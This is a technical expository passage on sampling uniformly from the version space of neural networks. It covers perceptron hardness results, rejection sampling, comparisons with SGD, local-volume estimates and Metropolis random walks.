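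The shares are never below 1/2 when the weights are binary, so we can estimate them all accurately. With 100 weights and 10,000 draws for each, the final count is typically within about 10% of the true count. Dividing the estimated count by $2^{100}$ gives the acceptance probability, even if that probability is far too small to measure by drawing random networks.

We can also use counting to sample. If 70% of the version space has $w_1 = +1$, we choose +1 with probability 0.7, count again with that weight fixed, and choose the next weight the same way. Small counting errors cause only small errors in the sampling probabilities. Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1986 that near-uniform sampling and approximate counting are equivalent, up to polynomial factors, for all self-reducible problems, in which fixing part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind.

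Fitting a network is self-reducible if the family of networks allows some weights to be frozen in advance. If a sampler works only when every weight is free, we can't use it after the first step, because some weights are then fixed. A sampler that works only on typical random data has a similar problem. Once we have fixed half of the weights at values chosen to suit the training set, the remaining problem no longer looks like a typical random one, and the sampler may fail on it. The equivalence is therefore mostly useful for worst-case guarantees.

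### Large networks are easy to fit

People train large networks successfully all the time despite these hardness results, partly because weights that fit the data are easy to construct when the network is large enough. Suppose the inputs are binary and no input appears with two different labels. We can then give the network one hidden neuron for each example with label 1, set that neuron's weights so that it responds only to that example's input, and let the output neuron respond if any hidden neuron does. This fits any labels, so the answer to Blum and Rivest's question is always "yes" for a network this large, and a sampler for it wouldn't help us split sets.

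Random data can also be much easier than the worst case. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues note in *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* that NP-completeness is often not enough to show that random problems are hard, even if P ≠ NP.

Finding one solution can be easy even when drawing one uniformly is hard. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani gave an example using cycles in a network of one-way streets. Finding some cycle is easy, but finding one that visits every junction exactly once is NP-hard. If each street is replaced with a chain of $k$ forks, each offering two routes, a cycle of $\ell$ streets becomes $2^{k\ell}$ different cycles, so longer cycles gain more copies. If the original network has cycles that visit every junction, then for large enough $k$ their copies outnumber all the other cycles combined, and a uniform draw would probably return one. An efficient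 uniform sampler would therefore solve the NP-hard problem.

This is a worst-case argument because it uses street maps designed to be difficult. To draw conclusions about typical training sets, we need a random model of the data in which fitting is easy but sampling is hard.

### A neuron with isolated solutions

The symmetric binary perceptron is such a model. It has $n$ weights, each +1 or −1, and $m = \lfloor \alpha n \rfloor$ training inputs $g_1, \dots, g_m$, whose entries are independent standard Gaussian numbers. A weight vector $w$ fits the data if

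$$|w \cdot g_a| \leq \kappa\sqrt{n} \quad \text{for all } a = 1, \dots, m$$

We can think of it as a neuron that outputs 1 when its weighted sum is close to zero, trained on random inputs that all have label 1. The constraint density $\alpha$ is the number of examples per weight, and $\kappa$ sets how close to zero the sum must be. Researchers call a weight vector that fits all the examples a solution, so the version space is the set of solutions.

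For a fixed $w$, each $w \cdot g_a/\sqrt{n}$ is a standard Gaussian variable $Z$, so $w$ fits one example with probability $P(|Z| \leq \kappa)$. The expected number of solutions is therefore $2^n P(|Z| \leq \kappa)^{\alpha n}$. It grows with $n$ if $\alpha$ is below

$$\alpha_{\text{SAT}}(\kappa) = -\frac{\log 2}{\log P(|Z| \leq \kappa)}$$

and shrinks if $\alpha$ is above it. At $\kappa = 1$, $P(|Z| \leq 1)$ is about 0.683 and $\alpha_{\text{SAT}}$ is about 1.82. A large expected number doesn't always mean that solutions usually exist, because a few unusual training sets could account for most of the total. In this model that doesn't happen. Perkins and Xu, and independently Abbe, Li and Sly, proved in 2021 that for large $n$ there are almost certainly solutions below $\alpha_{\text{SAT}}$ and almost certainly none above it.

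They also proved that almost every solution is isolated at every positive density, meaning we would have to change a constant fraction of its weights to reach another solution. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) gives an intuitive explanation. Flipping one weight changes each weighted sum by an amount of order 1. The sums are spread over a range of order $\sqrt{n}$, so around $\sqrt{n}$ of them are close enough to a limit for the flip to push them over it. The probability that none crosses its limit is about $e^{-c\sqrt{n}}$ for some constant $c$.

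For $n = 10{,}000$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, flipping a single weight breaks about 57 of the 10,000 constraints on average, and the chance that it breaks none is around $10^{-25}$. Flipping more weights breaks more constraints, but there are more combinations to choose from. It takes roughly 115 flips before there are enough combinations to expect one that breaks no constraints, so a typical solution differs from every other solution in at least about 1% of its weights.

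A few solutions aren't isolated. El Alaoui and Gamarnik (2024), in *Hardness of sampling solutions from the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, describe the fraction of non-isolated solutions as exponentially small in $n$. Gong and Li prove an upper bound of $e^{-c\sqrt{n}}$ on this fraction and argue that this is the right order, which the single-flip calculation supports. In either case, a uniform draw almost never returns one of these solutions.

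Efficient algorithms can still find solutions when the density is low, even though there is no obvious way to reach an isolated solution by gradual improvement. Gamarnik and colleagues show that, for small $\kappa$, an algorithm by Bansal and Spencer works up to a density of order $\kappa^2$.

### Why stable algorithms can't sample them

El Alaoui and Gamarnik proved that no stable algorithm can sample these solutions near-uniformly at any positive density below $\alpha_{\text{SAT}}$. An algorithm is stable if a small random change to the training inputs has little effect on the distribution of its output. The proof shows that the uniform distribution over solutions doesn't have this property.

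Collect the training inputs in a matrix $G$, draw an independent copy $G'$, and mix in a little of it:

$$G_t = tG + \sqrt{1 - t^2}\,G'$$

When $t$ is close to 1, $G_t$ is almost the same training set as $G$. The question is whether $G_t$ has any solution near a uniformly random solution $w$ for $G$.

The vector $w$ almost certainly stops being a solution, because some of its sums lie so close to their limits that a tiny change moves them past. With $n = 10{,}000$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$ again, noise only 0.35% as large as the inputs makes $w$ violate ten constraints on average, and the probability that $w$ remains a solution is about 1 in 22,000. As $n$ grows, the theorem covers even smaller noise, down to order $(\log n)/n$.

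For any other vector $v$ near $w$, the chance that $v$ fits $G_t$, given that $w$ fits $G$, is greatest when the two training sets are identical. The expected number of such vectors that fit $G_t$ is therefore no larger than the expected number that fit $G$, which is tiny because $w$ is isolated. So for some constant $\delta > 0$, $G_t$ almost certainly has no solution within $\delta n$ flips of $w$.

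These expectations are easiest to calculate if we choose $w$ first and then draw training inputs that it fits. This makes each training set more likely in proportion to its number of solutions. El Alaoui and Gamarnik can correct for this because the number of solutions in this model is almost always within a polynomial factor of its mean, so an event that is rare enough under the altered procedure is also rare under the original one.

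Nearly all of the uniform distribution has therefore moved a linear distance (at least $\delta n$ flips), a property called transport disorder chaos. The standard measure of this movement is the Wasserstein-2 distance $W_2$, which pairs up draws from two distributions as closely as possible and takes the root mean square distance between partners. Let $\mu_G$ be the uniform distribution on the solutions for $G$, and let $A_G$ be the distribution of the algorithm's output. The triangle inequality gives

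$$W_2(\mu_G, \mu_{G_t}) \leq W_2(\mu_G, A_G) + W_2(A_G, A_{G_t}) + W_2(A_{G_t}, \mu_{G_t})$$

The left side is at least of order $\sqrt{n}$, the largest order such a distance can have. The middle term on the right is much smaller because the algorithm is stable. The other two terms are the algorithm's sampling errors on $G$ and $G_t$. These errors have the same distribution because $G$ and $G_t$ do. The average error is therefore at least about half of the left side, so the output differs from a uniform draw in a constant fraction of the weights, even under the best possible pairing.

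A stable algorithm can still find solutions, but only unusual ones. If all the weighted sums stay well within their limits, a small change to the data doesn't break any constraint, so the algorithm can return the same weights.

El Alaoui and Gamarnik also rule out certain Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, for inputs whose entries are random signs. The circuits may have polynomial size and depth up to a small constant times $\log n/\log\log n$, or constant depth and size up to $\exp(n^c)$ for a small constant $c$. A known theorem implies that re-randomising a small share of the input bits of circuits this shallow rarely changes their output, so they are stable enough for the same argument to apply.

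### How far the theorem reaches

El Alaoui and Gamarnik note that two natural kinds of sampler are stable if their internal estimates change smoothly with the data. One kind sets the weights one at a time, drawing each from an estimate of its distribution given the previous ones. The other kind, diffusion samplers, gradually turns noise into a sample. Some iterative methods are also stable when they run for a fixed number of steps, but a long training run can amplify small differences, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover it.

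A random walk that flips one weight at a time also fails, because it can't leave an isolated solution without breaking a constraint. Simulated annealing, which allows violations at first and gradually penalises them more, could in principle get around this. El Alaoui and Gamarnik expect it to take exponential time but leave the question open.

Instability doesn't always mean that a problem is hard, though. In random XORSAT, each constraint fixes whether the sum of a few binary variables is odd or even. Gong and Li point out that its solutions can be isolated too, yet Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations, solves it quickly. The same method allows uniform sampling, since we can choose the free variables by coin flips and solve for the rest. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also cites work by Ma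 and Schramm on a problem that has disorder chaos but allows polynomial-time sampling. The perceptron has no known algebraic structure like XORSAT's, but that doesn't prove that no fast sampler exists.

El Alaoui and Gamarnik nevertheless believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can sample the symmetric binary perceptron at any positive density. They note that a proof would separate P from #P, the class of problems of counting solutions exactly. If exact counting were easy, sampling would be too, because we could choose one weight at a time in proportion to the counts. Separating these classes is far beyond current techniques. A proof that sampling is hard would even show that P ≠ NP, because an efficient algorithm for NP problems would make near-uniform sampling easy.

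The theorem also covers only a single neuron with binary weights and random inputs. It doesn't apply to the continuous-weight neuron with a guaranteed sampler, whose version space is convex, or to deep networks with continuous weights. But a gap between finding and sampling also appears in another problem, dividing the points of a random graph into two sets with as many edges as possible between them. An efficient algorithm finds near-optimal divisions, assuming a widely believed conjecture. Huang, Perkins and Potechin (2025) proved in *Hardness of Sampling for the Anti-Ferromagnetic Ising Model on Random Graphs* that stable algorithms can't sample accurately from the distribution that favours such divisions, once that preference is strong enough and the graph has enough edges per point.

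### Which solutions algorithms find

El Alaoui and Gamarnik's theorem leaves open whether a stable algorithm could find some isolated solutions, even if it samples them in the wrong proportions. Gong and colleagues studied this question for the more familiar one-sided neuron, which requires $w \cdot g_a \geq \kappa\sqrt{n}$. They proved that, for large $n$, a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842.

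Suppose an algorithm succeeds with high probability. If we change the data slightly, its output barely moves, but it should still be near an isolated solution of the new problem. A small ball around the original output would then contain exactly one new solution, with some probability $S$. Gong and colleagues split the ball into two parts so that the chances of finding a solution in each part have a product of at least $2S^2/9$. Nearby weight vectors tend to satisfy the same constraints, so a solution in one part makes a solution in the other more likely, or at least no less likely. Both parts therefore contain one with probability at least $2S^2/9$. The ball then has more than one solution, so

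$$\frac{2S^2}{9} \leq 1 - S$$

which gives $S \leq (3\sqrt{17} - 9)/4 \approx 0.842$. The bound is probably not tight. Gong and colleagues also proved that if a stable algorithm almost always finds some solution, it almost never finds an isolated one. For the symmetric neuron, their argument only works for a weaker kind of isolation, in which the nearest other solution may be fewer than $\sqrt{n}$ flips away.

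Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, proved a stronger result for online algorithms, which see the data for one weight at a time and must set that weight permanently before moving on. For both kinds of neuron, the probability that such an algorithm returns an isolated solution tends to zero, even with unlimited computing time. Two solutions that differ only in the last few weights are close together, so neither is isolated. To return an isolated solution, the algorithm must therefore choose the only correct sign for each of these weights, and Li and Schoenbach show that it almost never can.

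Physicists have predicted since 1989 that most solutions for the one-sided neuron are isolated, and Gong and Li recently gave the first proof, which covers every density and every $\kappa$. A near-uniform draw would therefore be isolated with probability close to 1. Stable algorithms find an isolated solution with probability at most 0.842, and online algorithms almost never do, so neither can sample near-uniformly from the one-sided neuron's version space.

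The solutions that algorithms do find appear to belong to rare, dense clusters. Abbe, Li and Sly proved in 2022 that at low densities there is a connected cluster of solutions that stretches almost all the way across the space of weight vectors, and that an efficient algorithm can find solutions in it. Stojnic (2025), in *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons*, estimated where dense clusters break up for the one-sided neuron with $\kappa = 0$. The estimate is close to the density at which the best practical algorithms stop working:

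| Examples per weight | What happens for the one-sided neuron, $\kappa = 0$ |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | Kim and Roche's 1998 algorithm provably works below this density |
| 0.1 | A 2025 algorithm by Li, Schramm and Zhou provably works up to here |
| 0.327 | Jo and Lee's 2026 online algorithm provably works below this density |
| 0.75–0.77 | The best practical algorithms stop finding solutions |
| 0.77–0.78 | Dense clusters break up, by Stojnic's estimate |
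| 0.833 | Solutions cease to exist |

Gamarnik and colleagues point out that, for the symmetric neuron, large connected clusters exist at every density below $\alpha_{\text{SAT}}$, including densities far above those at which any known algorithm succeeds. The existence of clusters therefore doesn't explain where algorithms fail. They attribute the failure to the overlap gap property, which in its simplest form means that no two solutions are an intermediate distance apart.

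As one random training set gradually changes into an unrelated one, a stable algorithm's output moves in small steps from a solution of the first to a distant solution of the second. At some point it would have to be at an intermediate distance from where it started. To rule this out, the property must also hold for pairs of solutions that belong to different training sets along the way.

Gamarnik and colleagues prove a version of the overlap gap property for groups of several solutions, which applies at densities above order $\kappa^2\log_2(1/\kappa)$. At $\kappa = 0.01$, ignoring constant factors, the known algorithms work up to a density of about 0.0001 and the property applies from about 0.0007, while solutions exist up to 0.14. The overlap gap property therefore limits the search for any solution, but only above a certain density, whereas transport disorder chaos rules out stable sampling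 at every positive density.

### When separate pieces matter

Some disconnection is harmless in large networks, as it was in the network with two weights. Swapping two hidden neurons together with all their connections leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 40 neurons has $40!$ equivalent orderings, or about $8 \times 10^{47}$. A sampler that explores only one of these orderings misses almost all of the volume but can still sample functions with exactly the right probabilities.

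A walk that takes small steps within the version space can give the wrong probabilities when separate pieces of that space contain different functions. Consider a network that outputs 1 if its input $x$ is within distance 1 of an adjustable centre $c$, where $c$ can be anywhere from −4 to 4. Two threshold neurons are enough to build it. Suppose the training inputs 0 and −3.5 both have label 0. Then $c$ must lie either between −2.5 and −1 or between 1 and 4. At the new input $x = 2$, every network in the left piece outputs 0, while two thirds of those in the right piece output 1. A uniform draw therefore outputs 1 with probability 2/4.5, or about 44%. The walk cannot cross between the pieces, so it would give either 0% or 67%, depending on where it started.

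The symmetric binary perceptron has both kinds of separation. The vectors $w$ and $-w$ always give the same output, so a sampler can miss one of them without harm. But two independent uniform draws typically agree on only about half of their weights, so their outputs on a new random input are almost independent. At $\kappa = 1$ each outputs 1 about 68% of the time, so they disagree on roughly 43% of new inputs. A sampler for this neuron has to reach an enormous number of isolated solutions that make different predictions, and treating solutions that differ only by swapping or relabelling weights as one still leaves too many to handle.

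## Guess and check: exact but exponentially slow

Guess and check can sample the version space of any network, however many pieces the space has. It works as follows:

1. Draw all the weights at random from the prior, for example uniformly from a box.
2. Run the network on the training inputs. If every output matches its label, return the weights. Otherwise discard them and go back to step 1.

Statisticians call this rejection sampling. Each guess is independent of the last, so the algorithm can't get stuck in one part of the version space.

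The output is an exact draw. Let $p$ be the acceptance probability, i.e. the chance that a single guess fits the training data, and let $A$ be any region of weight space. The algorithm returns a point in $A$ on try $t$ if the first $t - 1$ guesses fail and the next one lands in both $A$ and $V(S)$. Adding up over all $t$ gives

$$P(\text{output in } A) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-p)^{t-1}\, P(\theta \in A \cap V(S)) = \frac{P(\theta \in A \cap V(S))}{p}$$

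With a uniform prior, this is the volume of the part of $V(S)$ inside $A$ divided by the volume of $V(S)$, which is the definition of a uniform draw. The proof uses nothing about the network except that $p$ is positive.

The expected number of tries, $E$, is $1/p$. We always make one try, and with probability $1 - p$ it fails and we start over, so $E = 1 + (1-p)E$. In the nine-setting example $p$ is 6/9, so guess and check needs 1.5 tries on average. When $p$ is small, about one run in twenty needs more than $3/p$ tries.

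### The cost at chance level

Suppose a random network's predicted labels are independent, with every class equally likely. The network then fits $n$ binary labels with probability $2^{-n}$, so fitting 32 labels takes about 4.3 billion tries. With ten classes, fitting 30 labels takes about $10^{30}$ tries. A computer that checks a million networks per second would need 72 minutes for the first task and about $3 \times 10^{16}$ years for the second. Using a thousand such computers would allow only about ten more binary labels in the same time.

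The average acceptance probability over all possible labelings is also at chance level, $2^{-n}$, because each weight setting gives the $n$ training inputs exactly one of the $2^n$ binary labelings, so the acceptance probabilities add up to 1. Some labelings can be much easier to hit, but only if others are harder. If we choose the labels by flipping coins, the expected number of tries, averaged over labelings, is at least $2^n$ for any architecture.

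The labels people care about aren't random. If they follow a simple rule, $p$ can be far above $2^{-n}$, because random weights tend to produce simple functions, as Valle Pérez and colleagues found. If a fraction $q$ of the current version space labels the next example correctly, adding that example multiplies $p$ by $q$ and the expected number of tries by $1/q$. At chance level, $q$ is 1/2 and the expected number of tries doubles. If $q$ stays at 0.9, it grows by only 11% per example, so 100 more examples multiply it by about 38,000 instead of $10^{30}$. Guess and check therefore needs the fewest tries where uniform draws already predict well, but the number still grows exponentially for as long as those draws keep making mistakes at a steady rate.

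A bias toward simple functions can also make guess and check slower. Very small training sets usually contain both classes, but random networks often give every input the same label. If a random network gives two inputs the same label 80% of the time, it correctly labels a pair from opposite classes only about 10% of the time, compared with 25% for coin flips.

### Narrow teachers

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel et al., 2024) turned this idea into a guarantee about prediction. The paper assumes that a small network, the teacher, gives the correct label for every input. We draw the weights of a larger network, the student. Let $\tilde{p}$ be the probability that a random student computes the same function as the teacher. Such a student fits every possible training set, so $p$ is at least $\tilde{p}$ and the expected number of tries is at most $1/\tilde{p}$,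 however many examples we add.

The same number controls how well the result generalises. Imagine that we draw the whole sequence of guesses before seeing any data. A copy of the teacher turns up after about $1/\tilde{p}$ guesses, and guess and check stops there at the latest. In effect, the algorithm picks from a list of about $1/\tilde{p}$ networks that we fixed in advance. A network that is wrong on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits $N$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N \leq e^{-\varepsilon N}$. The chance that any such network on the list fits is therefore at most about $e^{-\varepsilon N}/\tilde{p}$, which is small once $N$ is well above $\ln(1/\tilde{p})/\varepsilon$. The list's length is itself random, and after allowing for this Buzaglo and colleagues prove that

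$$N > \frac{\ln(1/\tilde{p}) + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples are enough for the error to be below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

The bound is useful only if $\tilde{p}$ isn't too small, and a narrow teacher helps ensure this. Suppose every weight takes one of $Q$ values, including zero, and the student has one hidden layer and no thresholds. The student copies the teacher if some of its hidden neurons have the teacher's weights and the others have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of the others can take any values because they don't affect the output. With $d_0$ inputs, $d_1^*$ hidden neurons in the teacher and $d_1$ in the student, this fixes $d_0d_1^* + d_1$ weights, so $\tilde{p} \geq Q^{-(d_0d_1^* + d_1)}$.

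For example, suppose that a teacher has 2 hidden neurons, a student has 100, both take 10 inputs, and each weight is −1, 0 or 1. The student has 1,100 weights, but copying the teacher fixes only 120 of them. The bound guarantees an error below 10% with 95% confidence from about 1,430 examples, whereas the standard argument, which counts all $3^{1100}$ students, requires about 12,100. However, the corresponding limit on the expected number of guesses is $3^{120}$, or about $2 \times 10^{57}$. A uniform draw can come with a useful guarantee of accuracy even when guess and check is too slow to produce one.

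In deeper networks, the copied neurons must also give zero weight to every surplus neuron in the previous layer. Between two hidden layers with 10 neurons each in the teacher and 1,000 each in the student, copying the teacher fixes 10,010 of about a million weights and thresholds. Buzaglo and colleagues reduce this number to 2,100 by giving each neuron an additional scaling weight. Setting a neuron's scaling weight and threshold to zero switches it off, so its incoming weights no longer matter.

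It is unclear whether real data has a narrow enough teacher. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher would have to be for their bound to match the actual error of two image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For ResNet18, which has an error of 30%, the teacher could have at most an eighth as many channels per layer, or about 241,000 parameters. For ResNet50, which has an error of 25%, it could have at most a twentieth as many, or about 159,000 parameters. It is hard to believe that a network this small labels ImageNet perfectly when much larger ones get at least a quarter of the test images wrong, although Buzaglo and colleagues point out that ordinary training might fail to find such a network even if it exists. They also extend the bound to teachers that make some mistakes, but the number of examples needed then grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$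 instead of $1/\varepsilon$.

With continuous weights, a random student has zero probability of copying the teacher's weights exactly. But Madhow and Wang show that all the copied weights can vary a little without changing the function much, so the near-copies have positive volume. Small changes can grow from layer to layer, so their general guarantee gets weaker as the teacher gets deeper.

### Do random fits match trained networks?

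Buzaglo and colleagues were trying to explain an experimental claim from *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023). Chiang et al. reported that guess and check and other gradient-free methods reach test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when there are few training examples. They took this as support for the volume hypothesis.

The experiments used LeNet, a small image-recognition network with more than 10,000 weights. It had to tell apart two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), given 2 to 32 training images. Each weight was guessed independently from the range −1 to 1. The network was flexible enough to fit all the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so fitting the training images didn't guarantee good test accuracy.

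Among networks that classify every training image correctly, some do so by a wider margin and have a lower training loss. Chiang and colleagues therefore sorted the networks into bins by loss and compared guess and check with SGD only within each bin. They acknowledge in the slides for a talk that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most of the networks that guess and check finds have higher losses.

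Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found two problems with it. One was the range used to initialise the weights. Multiplying all the weights in a layer of a ReLU network by a positive constant changes the size of the output scores but not which class has the highest score. The width of the range therefore doesn't affect guess and check, but it greatly affects SGD. Weights between −1 and 1 produce very large scores, so the loss and its gradients are almost zero as soon as the classifications are right. SGD then effectively stops while some training images are still close to the decision boundary.

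They drew 2,000 networks with each method, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, properly scaled starting weights | 96.3% |

The first two rows reproduce the apparent tie. With better starting weights, SGD makes less than a quarter as many mistakes as guess and check. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, and further training almost always improved their test accuracy.

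Their other objection is about how to compare losses across networks of different widths. Scaling up the weights can make a correct classifier's loss as small as we like, so we have to divide the scores by something before computing the loss. Chiang and colleagues divided by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). Peleg and Hein divided by an estimate of how steeply the score can change with the input, which relates more directly to an image's distance from the decision boundary. The Frobenius norm can greatly overstate this steepness in wide layers. For example, a layer that passes 100 values through unchanged has a Frobenius norm of 10, even though its output changes only as fast as its input.

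Within a fixed bin of the first kind of loss, guess and check improves as the network gets wider, but within a fixed bin of the second kind, it gets worse. Peleg and Hein avoid this dependence on the choice of loss by using plain test accuracy as their main measure. For LeNet and two other architectures, they collected 100 fitting networks for each training set, with up to 32 images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10. SGD's accuracy improved with width, while the accuracy and acceptance probability of guess and check stayed about the same. Greater depth lowered both.

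I think Peleg and Hein's criticism of the tie is convincing.

If SGD sampled uniformly from the version space, its average accuracy would equal that of guess and check regardless of the starting weights, but here it is 13.5 percentage points higher. The architecture clearly contributes too, since a random network that fits 16 images is right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The result covers only tiny binary tasks. Pakman and colleagues used a different method to reach 600 examples and found that SGD's advantage generally shrinks with more data.

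### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander and colleagues study guess and check in matrix factorisation, where the task is to recover a matrix from a few measurements of it. The "network" is a product of weight matrices, with or without an activation function between them. In this model, guess and check generalises worse as width increases and better as depth increases. As far as they know, their result on width is the first proof that guess and check can generalise worse than gradient descent.

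Suppose we know three entries of a 2×2 matrix, 0.1 and 0.3 in the first row and 0.3 at the start of the second, and want the fourth. If the matrix is the product of two random matrices, as in a two-layer network with no activation function, each entry is a sum with as many terms as the network is wide. As the width grows, the entries, suitably scaled, approach independent Gaussians. In the limit, the three known entries give no information about the fourth.

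Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so its rows are nearly multiples of each other. The second row must then be about three times the first, which makes the fourth entry about 0.9. This is correct if the true matrix has rank one. Alexander and colleagues saw both effects in experiments, and gradient descent did well throughout.

In Peleg and Hein's image classifiers, by contrast, width made little difference to guess and check, and depth hurt it. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the one on width requires an activation function that is symmetric about the origin, which tanh is and ReLU isn't, and the one on depth covers only networks with no activation function. Peleg and Hein claim that depth is harmful only for very small training sets. They suspect that it would help guess and check if there were enough data, but nobody can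 currently run guess and check on enough data to find out.

### The volume around one trained network

Guess and check also measures $p$. If it takes a million guesses to find 100 networks that fit, $p$ is about one in 10,000. This method can't measure $p$ for a language model, because no random guess will ever fit. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates a different quantity, called local volume. This is the probability that random weights land in a region around one trained network, the anchor, where networks behave almost identically to it.

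They measure the difference in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two networks' predicted probabilities, averaged over a set of inputs, and usually set the limit at 0.01 nats. For a yes-or-no prediction, moving from 50% to 57% uses up this allowance. The procedure picks a random direction $u$ in weight space and searches for the distance $r(u)$ at which the divergence first reaches the limit. In $n$ dimensions, the volume of the region is

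$$\text{volume} = B_n\, \mathbb{E}\left[r(u)^n\right]$$

where $B_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 and the average is over all directions.

The exponent $n$ makes this average very hard to estimate. With 31 million weights, if the region extends one part in a million further in one direction than in another, the longer direction contributes about $3 \times 10^{13}$ times as much to the average. A few rare directions account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample almost certainly misses them.

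Importance sampling reduces the problem by choosing long directions more often and then correcting for this. For example, an ellipse that extends 1 unit horizontally and 4 units vertically from its centre has area $4\pi$. In two dimensions $B_n = \pi$, so a single random direction gives an estimate between $\pi$ and $16\pi$. If we instead halve each direction's horizontal component, double its vertical component, and divide the measured distance by the length of the resulting vector, every direction gives exactly $4\pi$. For a large network nobody knows the region's shape, so Scherlis and Belrose infer which directions are long from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam, a common optimiser, already keeps.

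Moving in some directions, such as changing the weights attached to pixels that are always blank, has no effect on behaviour, so the region is infinitely long in those directions. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight the volume by the Gaussian distribution used to draw the starting weights for training, which makes the result a probability. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate this probability at about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, or nearly 12 factors of ten per weight.

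The true probability could be much higher. The estimator is correct on average, but that average depends on rare, very large values, so a typical estimate is far too low. An estimate is unlikely to be far too high, because a non-negative estimate with the right average exceeds ten times the true value at most 10% of the time. Scherlis and Belrose can therefore treat whichever method gives the larger number as more accurate, but they say it is unclear how close even their best estimates are.

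Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the absolute figures. The local volume of Pythia 31M shrank as training progressed. Scherlis and Belrose also trained image classifiers to do well on the training set but badly on a separate set of images. These had smaller local volumes than normally trained classifiers, which fits the volume hypothesis. But the hypothesis is about the total volume of all the networks that generalise well or badly, so comparing the regions around individual networks can't confirm or refute it.

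A local volume and $p$ measure different sets of networks. The local region contains networks that behave like the anchor, whether or not they fit the training labels, and leaves out networks that fit the labels but behave differently elsewhere. It can also miss distant copies of the anchor, such as those with the same hidden neurons in a different order.

Measuring the region by how well its members fit the data would remove only some of these differences, because the search along each direction stops at the first boundary. In the earlier example of a network with an adjustable centre $c$, the version space consists of the intervals from −2.5 to −1 and from 1 to 4. A search from an anchor at $c = 2$ stops at 1 and 4, so it misses the left interval and gives a length of 3 instead of 4.5.

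## Random walks through weight space

A random walk starts from a network that already fits the data, which ordinary training can supply, and repeatedly makes small changes to its weights, whereas guess and check starts over after every failure. The walk is a Markov chain, meaning that each new position depends only on the current one and on chance. It is easy to design a chain whose long-run distribution is exactly uniform over the version space, but for general networks nobody knows how many steps the chain needs to get close to that distribution.

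### Staying inside the version space

The Metropolis algorithm is the simplest such design. From the current weights $\theta$, it proposes new weights $\theta'$ by adding a random change, drawn so that a change and its reverse are equally likely. If $\theta'$ fits every training example and lies in the allowed box, the walk moves there. Otherwise it stays at $\theta$ and counts $\theta$ again. As with hit-and-run, each step preserves the uniform distribution over the weights that meet both conditions.

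The walk converges to the uniform distribution from any starting point if it can reach every part of the version space. Gaussian steps make this possible in principle because they can have any length, but in practice the walk may almost never cross between separate parts. The earlier network with an adjustable centre $c$ is an example. Its version space consists of the intervals from −2.5 to −1 and from 1 to 4. A walk that starts at $c = 2$ and takes steps with a standard deviation of 0.25 has to jump a gap of eight standard deviations to reach the left interval. Even from $c = 1$, the closest point, the probability of doing so is about $6 \times 10^{-16}$ per step.

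After a million steps, this walk has covered the right-hand interval thoroughly, but it gives the input $x = 2$ the label 1 with probability 67%, when the correct probability is 44%. The error can't be detected from the record of the run, in which the first half agrees with the second and every average has settled.

Several walks from different starting points would reveal the problem, but only if at least one started in each interval. If the starting points come from ordinary training, its implicit bias may mean that no walk starts in some regions. Longer steps would solve the problem in one dimension. With thousands of weights, however, a long random step almost always makes the network fail to fit some training example, so the walk barely moves, much like a one-flip walk at an isolated solution.

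### Letting the walk make mistakes

We can let the walk cross such gaps by passing through settings that don't fit. Let $E(\theta)$ be the number of training examples that $\theta$ gets wrong. We give each setting a probability proportional to $e^{-E(\theta)/T}$, which is a Boltzmann distribution with temperature $T$. The Metropolis walk now accepts a move from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ with probability $\min(1, e^{-(E(\theta') - E(\theta))/T})$, so it always accepts a move that doesn't add mistakes and sometimes accepts one that does.

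*From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) notes that the distribution becomes flat over the solutions as the temperature goes to zero. We can also get uniform draws at any positive temperature by ignoring the positions that don't fit, because every fitting setting has $E = 0$ and therefore the same density. In the example, the settings between −1 and 1 make one mistake. At $T = 0.5$ they have about 14% of the density of a fitting setting, which is enough for the walk to cross this region regularly, and roughly 90% of the positions it visits still fit.

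Large networks rarely have such a convenient temperature. When $T$ is high, the network makes mistakes at almost every position, and at infinite temperature the walk is a slow form of guess and check. When $T$ is low, the walk gets trapped again.

The number of mistakes also doesn't show which way to move, because it is constant except for sudden jumps. Samplers for larger networks therefore usually replace it with a smooth loss such as the cross-entropy, whose gradient can guide the walk. For a single example with two possible labels, this loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the network's score in favour of the correct label.

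The replacement changes the target distribution. Suppose two networks both classify the example correctly, with scores of 1 and 3. Uniform sampling gives them equal weight, but their losses are about 0.313 and 0.049, so the Boltzmann distribution favours the more confident network by a factor of 1.3 at $T = 1$, 14 at $T = 0.1$, and $3 \times 10^{11}$ at $T = 0.01$. With this loss, lowering $T$ makes the distribution over fitting networks less uniform.

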